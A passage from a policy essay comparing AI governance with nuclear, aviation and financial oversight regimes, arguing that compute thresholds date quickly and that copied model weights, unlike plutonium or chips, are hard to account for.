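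AI also changes much faster. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is about the same as it was decades ago, so the IAEA can keep looking for the same quantity. If the compute needed for a given AI task fell 13-fold a year, as fast as the price of running models, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 770 in a year and 59 in two. Even if it fell only fivefold a year, the task would take 400 chips after two years. A chip threshold that makes sense when governments sign an agreement could miss most dangerous uses by the time a slow committee revised it.

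The aviation programme avoids much of this problem by assessing the regulator. Its criteria, such as whether a country has enough qualified inspectors, still apply when Boeing launches a new aircraft. A licence condition for AI could similarly require that a government be able to inspect data centres, obtain developers' records and act on a bad result. The Common Criteria experience suggests that tests of the models themselves would need much more frequent updates.

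Copying a model's weights is harder to detect than stealing plutonium. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, careful accounting should eventually show that it is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an inspector can't tell whether they have been stolen by checking that every file is still there. Chips are more like plutonium because a stolen chip leaves a gap in the inventory, which inspectors can find by counting.

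Copying also weakens penalties imposed after the fact. The FAA can stop a country's airlines from adding routes until its regulator improves, and FATF can return a country to the grey list. These penalties have no equivalent for weights that a developer has already published, because withholding the next shipment of chips does not remove the copies. Conditions meant to prevent harm from copied weights would have to apply before release, and protection against theft would have to be in place before training produces weights worth stealing.
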